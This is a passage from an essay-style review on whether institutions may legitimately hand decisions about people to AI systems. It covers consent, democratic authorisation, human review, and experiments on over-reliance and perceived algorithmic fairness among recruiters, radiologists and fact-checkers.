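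To illustrate the second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free. Workers understand that this is meant to save space and time, but they can't find anything without the computer. This hardly matters for books and DVDs. Danaher fears that tax offices and courts will come to depend on algorithms in the same way, with each step looking sensible because the results keep improving.

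He sets a fairly high standard of understanding. Taxpayers must not only know that a program picks out likely evaders but also be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code. Trade secrets and official secrecy often prevent this. Building new systems on top of old ones makes it harder still, as does machine learning, because the program derives its own rules from data.

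Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. Better detection of tax evasion pays for public services. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' implicit bias, and that some of the majority's unease may come from losing a bias in its favour. So gains in accuracy and fairness can outweigh the loss of understanding even if they don't restore it. If governments weigh these benefits as Danaher does, better AI will give them a respectable reason to accept procedures that citizens can't understand.

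Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer can't assess a system that nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts will depend on the specialists, which is epistocracy again. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the other systems might not help much either. He mentions teams of humans and computers that play chess together. The human partner in a successful team mostly defers to the computer, and top players can be a handicap because they second-guess it too often.

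One could reply that nobody can inspect a judge's mind either. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people are. Language models can also now write an opinion in plain English. One might argue that if the opinion is accurate and persuades informed readers, a litigant gets as much from it as from most human judges.

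Persuasive reasons may not be the real ones. If software rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but her rejection letter gives lack of experience as the reason, she will contest the wrong thing. Human officials also give false reasons, although, as Caputo explains, American administrative law requires government agencies to give the true reasons for their actions, not justifications they made up afterwards. He thinks that methods for inspecting an AI model's internal workings and written reasoning could eventually provide a better guarantee of true reasons than anyone has with human officials. That would answer much of Danaher's worry about understanding, but it would not explain why the people running the system are entitled to use it on others.

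### What valid consent would need

The simplest answer to Estlund's question is "you agreed". According to Stone and Mittelstadt, consent counts only if it is informed and voluntary, and consent to automated decisions is often neither.

People can't consent to a system they don't know about, and organisations often don't disclose that they use one. Someone who does know may also need to understand what data the system learned from, how the organisation uses its output and what is likely to happen to her as a result. Better documentation would help, but Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some people will still be unable or unwilling to learn enough to consent meaningfully.

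Voluntariness is the more serious problem, because consent is voluntary only if the person has a reasonable alternative. A defendant has only one court to go to. In some industries every provider may use automated decisions, and even where alternatives exist, they may be out of reach. A school with ordinary admissions may be too far away, for example. People who are poor or marginalised have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid. A job applicant who needs money for this week's rent can't wait for an employer who interviews in person.

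People should also be able to withdraw consent to anything that lasts. Suppose the applicant agrees to automated screening and later learns that the software scores her tone of voice. If she can only withdraw by giving up her application, being able to withdraw doesn't help her. For withdrawal to be a real option, the employer must have someone who will consider her application afresh without holding her objection against her. Some laws give people a right to refuse automated decisions, but that right has little value without such a person.

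Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-stakes uses, where people can reasonably go without what is offered. This gives premise 4 considerable support, because a person's agreement does less to legitimise the use when the job or benefit is more important.

But people rarely consented to human officials either. Estlund accepts that most citizens never agreed to their government's authority, and he proposes "normative consent" instead. An authority binds a person as if she had agreed when it would have been morally wrong for her to refuse if asked. He thinks a decent jury system has this kind of authority. The benefits office might have it too, if the software makes fewer mistakes and the money it saves pays for staff to hear appeals. A claimant who insisted on a slower and less accurate official would make other people wait longer for their money, and perhaps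 that would be wrong.

An office could use this defence only under strict conditions. Estlund requires that the procedure's accuracy be recognisable from all reasonable points of view, so a vendor that keeps its error rates secret can't use the defence. He also limits the idea to authority and says it is less plausible for coercion and other invasive acts. For example, a patient's refusal of an operation still counts even if the reason for it is bad.

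Stone and Mittelstadt answer the point about human officials differently. They assume that powers the law has already legitimised, such as an employer's right to hire, need no new permission, and they focus on new relations of power. When courts adopted the risk score COMPAS, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who would be detained before trial, and judges began to exercise their own power differently. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI creates a new need for legitimacy when a government uses it in systems that are already coercive.

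The answer probably depends a lot on how much discretion the outsider gets. A vendor has little power of its own over applicants if it applies a supermarket's written criteria, but a great deal if it decides for itself what makes a good employee and sells the same definition to every supermarket in the country.

### Permission from the public

If individual consent usually can't be obtained, the public might give permission collectively. Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that decision-makers should justify their systems with *public reasons*. In John Rawls's political philosophy, these rest on widely accepted beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science, not on any one religion or moral outlook. A bank could defend its lending software to a rejected customer in terms that she too has reason to accept.

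Stone and Mittelstadt think this asks too much of public reason. Rawls meant it for basic constitutional questions, where citizens agree on enough to reach an answer. Automated decisions raise much more detailed questions. A program that predicts reoffending can raise fewer false alarms about people who would have stayed out of trouble, or it can miss fewer people who will reoffend. Reasonable people disagree about the right balance because they disagree about what prison does to people and how much risk a community should bear. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for fairly uniform groups, such as members of one profession.

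Stone and Mittelstadt have more hope for *democratic authorisation*, in which citizens have equal influence over who gets power and within what limits. Citizens wouldn't have to vote on every algorithm. Parliament decides who may sell insurance and on what conditions, but it doesn't set individual premiums. Legislatures and regulators could likewise set the rules for automated decisions and leave the technical choices to experts. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

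Administrative law offers more detailed conditions. Legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims, and Caputo draws on the American rules for doing this safely:

- The legislature must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be extremely explicit if it wants to hand over a question of major importance.
- Agencies have to consider the whole record of evidence and state their true reasons. Courts can check this even when they can't judge whether the decision was correct.
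- Agencies must announce proposed rules and consider the public's comments, which may contain local knowledge that the agency lacks.
- When agencies decide individual cases, they must follow fair procedures.

Caputo presents these lessons as preliminary and applies them to decisions about how to govern AI itself, such as what level of risk should require a company to test a model more thoroughly. Extending them to benefit claims is reasonable, since agencies already decide such claims. But the conditions work because a court can overturn an agency's decision when the agency breaks them, so someone would need the same power over the software's decisions.

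Democratic authorisation does not require each person's consent. A claimant who voted against the government is subject to its software like everyone else, so *unconsented delegation* can be legitimate. Whether it wrongs her depends partly on who authorised the system, whether she can learn the real reasons for its decision, and whether she can get that decision changed.

### How work on bias can lend authority

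Powles and Nissenbaum's criticism of research on bias is partly about authority. They argue that bias is a social problem and that treating it as a computational one hides its causes. Their example of how success can backfire is facial recognition that works badly on women of colour because the training data contain too few of them. Equalising the data, they say, "merely co-opts designers". The system would then identify these women as reliably as anyone else, wherever the police or a company chose to use it, which would not help a woman who objects to being watched. According to a summary of the essay by the language company cApStAn, Powles and Nissenbaum want people to ask whether anyone should build such systems at all, and who decides.

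Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about research on fairness in machine learning. Researchers who ask how an institution can use its power fairly tacitly accept that it should have that power. The public may accept this too, because people become reluctant to question an institution they deal with every day, and because automated decisions can look objective even when they aren't. Public acceptance is therefore poor evidence of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt compare it to the good reputations Enron and Volkswagen had before their misconduct came out. Surveys of decision subjects can show whether they accept a system, but not whether an institution is entitled to use it.

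An audit can lend a program authority. Suppose a city wants to use a program that predicts which parents will neglect their children. Opponents say it flags too many poor families, the vendor corrects this, and the council then approves the program. Nobody has answered the parents who objected to the predictions themselves, but their case now looks weaker because the best-known complaint has been resolved. Some vendors already advertise the bias audits they have passed, presumably because they expect a similar effect.

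None of this is a good reason to leave a biased system uncorrected while people are subject to it. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves say that good ends can make it permissible to use illegitimate power, giving the example of apartheid South Africa enforcing its law against murder. By the same reasoning, correcting a program that already influences bail decisions can be right even if courts should never have bought it. The objection is much stronger before adoption, when the council can still refuse the system.

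### What a correct decision can lack

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that people could be wrong to let a system make certain grave decisions even if it is accurate and unbiased and everyone can see how it works. She relies on *recognition respect*, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall described as the respect that everyone deserves simply as a moral agent. She argues that someone facing life in prison, or the refusal of cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates how it will affect their particular life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.

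In her view, an AI system can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reports its output doesn't do it either. The loss is greatest where the decision-maker already has duties towards the person the decision is about, as judges have towards defendants and doctors towards patients. Susienka believes that handing over a decision also harms the people who do so. Judges who have to pass sentence keep asking themselves whether the punishment is just, and they would have less occasion to ask if software chose the sentence.

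Having a human sign off on the decision might not help. Susienka cites Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise such systems may be reluctant to intervene and can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for something they only partly control.

Part of her argument is too strong. She says that we can't learn anything about an individual case from probability, and that a person deserves a judgement about herself rather than a report on people like her. But a surgeon who recommends an operation because nine in ten similar patients recover also relies on other people's results, and her patient would want her to. A defendant in Wisconsin similarly objected that COMPAS used statistics about other offenders. Solove and Matsumi report that the state's Supreme Court rejected the complaint and held that the score gave the judge "more complete information".

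The argument for recognition still holds without this claim. A patient may reasonably want to hear the recommendation from a doctor who has considered her case, even if the software would have said the same. But Susienka mainly compares a human and an AI that reach the same conclusion, which doesn't show how much accuracy people should give up for recognition. A man wrongly jailed by a conscientious judge may not think recognition was worth the loss of accuracy. Some human decisions also involve little recognition. A reviewer with 10,000 benefit claims to check is unlikely to think much about each claimant's life.

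Susienka argues for a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. The case for this right is strong in criminal sentencing and fairly weak in routine benefit renewals.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

The father who can't communicate after a stroke is a harder case, because being right about him means doing what he would have wanted. If an AI system can predict his answer about the feeding tube better than his daughter can, ignoring its prediction seems disrespectful to him.

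Even here, accuracy doesn't give a right to decide. An old friend who has played cards with the father every week for thirty years might also guess better than the daughter. Nobody would say that the friend may overrule her, though she would be foolish not to ask him. The prediction is likewise good evidence that she ought to consider.

How much more say the software should have depends on why the daughter gets to decide for her father. If the only reason is that she presumably knows his wishes best, software that predicts them better undermines her position. If he appointed her, the appointment stands, however accurate the software becomes. Some people would say that being his daughter is enough. In that case, a better prediction doesn't threaten her authority, but it may be harder to explain why she should follow his wishes rather than her own.

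Accuracy is also difficult to establish. The father can't say whether the prediction was right. Researchers could test the system on people who are still able to answer, by asking what they would want in an imagined illness, but people may feel differently once they are ill. And a single figure for accuracy hides which mistakes the system makes. Take an invented group of 100 patients, of whom 60 would want the tube and 40 would not:

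| Who decides | Correct decisions | No tube for a patient who wanted it | Tube for a patient who did not want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| AI system | 80 | 15 | 5 |

The system is right more often, but three times as many patients die without a treatment they would have accepted. If that mistake is more than twice as bad as giving an unwanted tube, the relatives do better overall. More generally, if wrongly withholding the tube is *w* times as bad as wrongly giving it, and *q* is the chance that the patient would refuse, the daughter should refuse on his behalf only when

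*q* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

With *w* = 3, she needs to be more than 75% sure. The father's own view of *w* should count here, and it can if the system reports a probability instead of only "no tube".

Danaher's concern about understanding also applies here. If the system cites three letters in which the father described his brother's last months in hospital, the daughter can read them and judge whether they support its conclusion. She may know, for example, that he wrote them in the worst week of his life. If the system gives her only a percentage, she can only defer to it or ignore it.

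Neither the software's prediction that a father would refuse nor his daughter's guess is an actual refusal, so this objection doesn't favour one over the other. Susienka's argument does favour the daughter, who can take responsibility for the decision and has a relationship with her father that the software lacks. But her father might not have wanted her to bear that responsibility. Some parents would rather rely on a program than leave a child wondering for years whether she let them die too soon.

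Letting the patient decide in advance comes closest to solving the consent problem. While he is well, he can authorise a particular system and choose whether its prediction will bind his daughter or only advise her. The system's authority would then come from his consent rather than its accuracy, so a mediocre system he had chosen would have a better claim to decide than an excellent one he had never heard of.

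The authorisation would have to meet the same conditions as any other consent. He should know which of his records the system will read, how often it errs and in which direction, and whether the hospital may use a later version than the one he saw. If a care home required him to sign before admitting him, he would have no real alternative. Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet, because the system comes into use only after the stroke, when he can no longer change his mind. The document should therefore name someone who can stop the system's use, most obviously his daughter. He might also limit the authorisation to certain treatments.

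Advance authorisation doesn't help people who have never been able to make such decisions, or the many who will not get round to it. If a hospital used the system for everyone who hadn't opted out, it would be treating silence as agreement, but nobody can consent unintentionally. Estlund makes this point about citizens who supposedly consent to their government just by living under it, and it applies to these patients too. The hospital can offer the prediction to their families as evidence, but it can't claim that the patients chose to let the system decide.

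## Experiments on accuracy and reliance

Psychologists who studied how people use algorithms first worried about algorithm aversion, the opposite of the worry in premise 2. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* traces this research to Paul Meehl's work in 1954. It also cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who reported in 2015 that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly.

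More recent experiments test whether aversion is the usual reaction by varying how good the AI is, or whether a particular answer is right, and measuring what people do. If aversion were the usual reaction, people wouldn't hand over more decisions as a system improved, or would do so only once it stopped making visible mistakes.

People can follow an AI more often without over-relying on it. Suppose a recruiter who is right 72% of the time on her own gets advice that is right 85% of the time, and she can't tell the good advice from the bad. She is justified in accepting all of it, even though 15% of it will be wrong. Rejecting correct advice is also a mistake, and in several of these experiments it did more harm than accepting wrong advice.

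### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He presented these as applications to a large organisation, but he had built them from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills. The recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability, so he could use the test scores to mark each decision right or wrong. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

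He randomly assigned the recruiters to get recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, or to get none. He told them how accurate their system was, and they practised with it on eight applications, with feedback. The results below are estimates from the last 32 applications, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics. They leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

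| Accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters followed the better systems much more often, as premise 2 predicts. The evidence that they also checked less is more mixed. Those with the 85% system spent far less time on each application than those with the 75% system, but about as much as those with no AI, so the weaker AI made people work longer. The groups barely differed in how often they clicked to open parts of an application.

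The experiment is best known for the claim that worse AI led to better decisions. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point between the two imperfect systems, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, recruiters using the weaker system scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference.

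Dell'Acqua estimated that recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with none, though the difference was not significant. Some popular accounts have claimed that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse, including a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

The table also suggests that over-reliance was not the recruiters' main problem. The 85% system was wrong in 15 cases out of 100, but its users overrode it in about 26. Even if they had caught all 15 errors, they would have overridden about 11 correct recommendations. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85% instead of 74%.

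The weaker system mostly helped experienced recruiters, raising their accuracy by about 3 points, compared with less than half a point for the others. But experienced recruiters gained less than the others from the near-perfect system, about 11 points against 17. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experts are more willing to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is poor and hurts when it is excellent. These comparisons are between small groups, so they are fairly weak evidence. If the pattern is real, the people best able to challenge a system will seem more of a nuisance as it improves.

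### Radiologists who gained nothing from good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimate of the probability of each condition, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

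By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions. They also took 4% longer with the AI than without it. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never saw, did make them more accurate.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also did harm when the radiologist had been confident, and right, that there was nothing to find.

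To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists put on each source of evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds before seeing it)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction is new evidence that should triple the odds. She ought to raise her estimate to 43%, but with these weights she raises it only to 28%.

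This error alone would still leave her better off with the AI than without it. But the radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same image they had seen. Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is well above average, she treats it as further evidence of the condition and raises her estimate. But the AI probably reacted to the same shadow, so its lower figure may be a reason to lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring this overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments.

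So the same people relied on the AI too little overall but too much in certain cases. Telling them either to trust it more or to trust it less would correct one error and worsen the other.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who ought to read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, the $10 cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of missing a disease. They concentrated on airspace opacity, a cloudiness in the lungs. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. Radiologists should be involved in more cases as that cost rises, but never in more than about half. In most of the cases that involve them, they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction.

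The usual form of human review was therefore rarely the best arrangement for these radiologists. It would be the best much more often if they combined the two sources of evidence correctly. Agarwal and colleagues think training might help but did not test it.

### Less effort without worse decisions

The radiologists all used the same AI, so their experiment can't show what happens as a system gets better. A second experiment by some of the same researchers comes closer to showing this. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and earned 35 cents for every correct answer, plus a chance at $20. Each statement appeared with an estimate from OpenAI's model GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that,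 for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. In Athey and colleagues' hiring model, a drop in effort like this can make a more informative AI worse for the employer. In this experiment, the drop was too small to cancel the benefit of the information, and people did best when they saw the AI's exact assessment of every statement they judged. In a second round, they got 72.3% right with the AI's help and 68.9% without it.

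Saving effort seems to have been reasonable, because people spent their time on the statements where the AI helped least, and their own judgment added something there. When the AI gave even odds, they were right about 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they relied on it too little and would have done better to accept its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. For example, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

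These results support the behavioural half of premise 2, that people check less when the AI seems surer, but they are evidence against the concern that less checking makes the final decisions worse. The two studies of changing AI quality therefore disagree about the quality of the final decisions, which matters most to the people subject to them. Dell'Acqua's evidence of harm is borderline, and the fact-checking study deserves more weight because it is much larger and included a second round that tested its predictions. But its participants were amateurs judging trivia who learned the right answer after each statement, whereas a benefits reviewer seldom finds out which claims she approved by mistake.

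### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Over-reliance is much clearer when people ask a chatbot for the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

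In the first of three studies, 121 people solved seven such problems alone, and another 238 could consult ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each problem, chosen at random, with a short explanation supporting it.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people working alone, by about 12 points out of 100, although roughly half of what it told them was false. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

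Accepting four out of five wrong answers is over-reliance, but asking the chatbot was still reasonable. Averaged over the two kinds of problem, people with access got about 51% right, compared with 46% for those working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with other chatbots, access would improve their accuracy on average with any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. The study is therefore much better evidence that people miss an AI's errors than that consulting it makes them less accurate. Missing errors is what matters for someone whose job is to review an AI's decisions.

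A second study, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Regular users of the chatbot who were under time pressure got 71% right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. Hurried people gained a lot from its correct answers but rarely overcame its wrong ones, which is worrying for any office that gives its reviewers too many cases. In a third study, with 450 people, paying participants for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it.

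Shaw and Nave varied whether each answer was right but not the chatbot's overall reliability, so they did not test whether people check a more reliable system less. They found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The finding about trust fits premise 2 if improving AI raises people's trust in it. But people who already trust AI may differ from others in many ways, so a sceptic who came to trust it more might not behave as they do.

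Puzzle solvers believed a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while radiologists gave too little weight to a system more accurate than most of them. One likely reason is that the puzzle solvers had asked for help and so probably doubted their own answers, whereas the radiologists got the AI's prediction whether they wanted it or not. The radiologists were also experts at the task, and the chatbot gave reasons while the X-ray software gave only a number. No experiment here separates these explanations, but all three suggest that over-reliance will be worst where a tired or inexperienced official asks a language model what to do with a case.

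### The pressure to remove the reviewer

In most of these experiments, people using an accurate AI system did worse than the system would have done alone. Recruiters using the system that was 85% accurate were right 74% of the time. Fact-checkers using GPT-4o were right 72.3% of the time, but would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had accepted its verdict on every statement. In radiology, the AI alone did better than radiologists using it, even in the cases where its help improved their readings.

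Figures like these give a manager a respectable reason to remove the recruiter. At $40 an hour and 19 seconds per application, a recruiter's review costs about 20 cents per applicant, and at the firm with the 85% system it makes decisions 11 points less accurate. Removing the recruiter saves money and reduces errors, so even a diligent manager who cares about applicants might do it.

The pressure to delegate also grows as AI improves. With the 75% system, recruiters ended up about as accurate as the AI alone, so the manager could keep them without losing accuracy. With the 85% system, they were less accurate than the AI alone. This strongly supports premise 1. It also suggests another way that the result predicted by premise 2 could come about. Individual reviewers may keep overriding the AI far too often, as Dell'Acqua's experts did, and the institution may delegate to the AI for that reason.

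The comparison doesn't justify removing people from every case. In the fact-checking study, accuracy was highest when the AI settled the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest, at 74.9% compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Showing people the AI's assessment of the remaining statements added almost nothing, as in radiology. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, would greatly reduce the share of statements worth giving to people and nearly eliminate the advantage over full automation. That estimate assumes people would respond to the new model's assessments as they did to the old one's.

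In the radiology experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve, so a hospital that wanted to keep only the radiologists who use AI well couldn't use either to choose them.

A better objection to removing the reviewer is that these scores leave a lot out. Dell'Acqua told his recruiters to ignore everything except mathematical ability. A real recruiter might notice that an applicant's dates don't add up, or that she has spent ten years doing the job under another title. The clinical history made radiologists more accurate because it contained information the AI did not have. The moral reasons for having a person decide don't depend on accuracy, so a manager who only compares 85% with 74% leaves them out.

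### Deciding when nobody is affected

Unlike most records from real institutions, experiments can isolate the effect of a better system. A hospital that buys excellent software may also have excellent doctors, and if its staff defer to the software, it is hard to tell why. Dell'Acqua assigned good and bad AI at random, so the difference between 53% and 74% is very likely due to the AI's quality. He also knew the right answer in every case, which is necessary for distinguishing justified reliance from over-reliance.

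One weakness of these experiments is their low stakes. A fact-checker who gets a statement wrong loses out on 35 cents, and a puzzle solver may lose nothing. People might well check more carefully if a mistake could deny someone treatment. However, participants in the radiology experiment knew that the cases were old, yet they were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the results. Knowing that no patient's care was at stake doesn't seem to have made these experts careless, though they were doing familiar work.

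The experiment's short length is a bigger problem, because the recruiters worked with their AI for about an hour. Dell'Acqua had also told them how accurate it was, whereas an official who uses the same system for two years learns about it from a vendor's brochure and the few mistakes she hears about. She may become more careful after a bad error or stop checking after a thousand uneventful cases, and an hour-long experiment can't show which. The participants also couldn't abolish the reviewer's job, as an institution does when it delegates on a large scale.

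The experiments provide the least evidence on premises 3 and 4. No one's life depended on the judgments about Wikipedia trivia. The recruiters had reason to believe that they were judging real applicants, and they still followed the better AI more often, so knowing that their decisions could affect someone else's prospects did not stop them from delegating. But Dell'Acqua had no group making a comparable decision about themselves, so his results can't show whether people hand over other people's decisions more readily than their own, as the benefits-office calculation predicts for reviewers who bear only part of the loss.

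A fairly simple experiment could test that by giving two groups the same problems and the same AI, then paying one group for each correct answer and paying a stranger for each correct answer from the other. If the second group checked the AI's answers less, and the gap widened as the AI improved, that would supply the missing link in the argument. Researchers could then tell some participants that the stranger had asked for a person to decide, and see whether they checked more carefully.

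## Experiments and surveys on fairness and on being decided about by AI

The experiments with recruiters, radiologists and puzzle solvers varied the AI's accuracy but not its fairness, so they can't show whether people also delegate more to a fairer system. Researchers studying fairness have mostly questioned the people a decision would affect, or onlookers, and less often the officials and managers who might hand it over. The reactions of applicants and the public still matter to the argument, because an employer has less reason to hold back if they object less to a fairer system. If applicants would welcome such a system, the lack of formal consent also matters less.

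### The appeal of an impartial machine

In 2015 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights asked people about automated border checks, and most said they would prefer a machine because it would not discriminate against them. The agency's head recalls this in the World Economic Forum article *Why we can’t leave AI to the machines* (2023), which gives no figures. Researchers have since tested the idea in online experiments.

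In the first study, about 120 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager chose the staff and one where an AI program did. Participants rated the AI as more impartial, by about 4 points on a scale from −10 to +10, but 77% wanted the manager to decide about them. On average, participants thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager, and one explained that a machine would not consider their charm.

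In the second, 369 people chose between a biased human and an AI that ignored characteristics such as gender and age. The decisions were about hiring, redundancy, university admission and loans.

| Direction of the human's bias | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 37% |
| Unknown | 63% |
| Against the participant | 81% |

A third experiment asked people to imagine that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. Of those who imagined being respected, 19% wanted an AI interviewer, compared with 41% of those who imagined being looked down on.

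People value impartiality mostly when they expect partiality to hurt them. Believing that the AI was fairer did not make most people choose it, and even most of those who imagined being looked down on preferred the manager. The second experiment also described the AI as having no demographic preferences, which no vendor could honestly promise.

One might expect groups that face more prejudice to like AI more. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) suggests that women may turn to algorithms hoping for a neutral evaluation. In two other experiments, which used digital interviews, algorithms made the process seem less fair overall, but applicants who had experienced discrimination tended to view them more positively than other applicants did.

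The officials and managers who would do the delegating may feel differently. A manager who likes to hire people from his old university, like the applicant whom the bias favours, would lose something if an impartial program decided. This fits Athey and colleagues' model, in which a manager who wants to discriminate works harder to avoid a fair recommendation. But a manager who worries that others will accuse him of prejudice might be glad to let the program decide. These experiments can't show which reaction is more common, so they support the fairness half of premise 2 only weakly.

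### When an algorithm discriminates

A system's reputation for impartiality can reduce people's outrage when it discriminates. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told Americans about a fictional technology firm that hired almost no women. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women lower ratings, and others read that an algorithm had. Among the 770 participants included in the analysis, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's.

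Participants seem to have been less outraged by the algorithm because they thought it was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist. This difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. The gap was fairly modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and smaller still (about 0.26) in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

The first 240 participants showed no statistically significant difference in outrage, so Bigman and colleagues recruited more. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers registered the extension in advance, and the result held after a correction for the extra testing. Five further studies found the same pattern for discrimination by race, age or gender.

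Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage at discrimination was high whether an algorithm or a person was responsible, but slightly lower when it was an algorithm. This gap appeared among employees who rated their own knowledge of AI higher, but not among those who rated it lowest.

People who are less outraged by what an algorithm does aren't necessarily less outraged at the company using it. In another of these experiments, people rated their anger at a company before and after learning that it had discriminated. Beforehand, they were angrier at a company that screened applications by algorithm than at one that used a specialist (24 against 11 out of 100). Afterwards the ratings were 64 and 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly.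 In a later experiment, participants were also less likely to find a discriminating company legally liable if it had used an algorithm.

Companies that used an algorithm also got less credit for good results. When the hiring process favoured gender equality, positive evaluations averaged 42 for the company with the algorithm and 51 for the one with the specialist. An employer that adopts fairer AI to improve its reputation may therefore gain less than it expects.

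More worryingly, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* that people are less willing to act against outcomes that may be discriminatory when an algorithm produces them, because they think algorithms are more likely than humans to treat everyone equally. Members of stigmatised groups share this belief. If a rejected applicant assumes that software can't be prejudiced, she may not complain, and people who hear her story may not either.

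This is the best support so far for the idea that perceived fairness leads people to check less. But people can see a system as fair even if it hasn't become fairer, so this perception could reduce scrutiny of bad systems as much as good ones. Not all the evidence agrees, either. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. That was a conference poster and deserves less weight than the larger set of experiments on outrage, but Yochanan Bigman worked on both. The effect may well depend on details of the case not yet identified. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, also describe the earlier findings cautiously, saying that people from groups protected by discrimination law may not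 react negatively to discriminatory algorithms "under some circumstances".

### Approval of fairer systems

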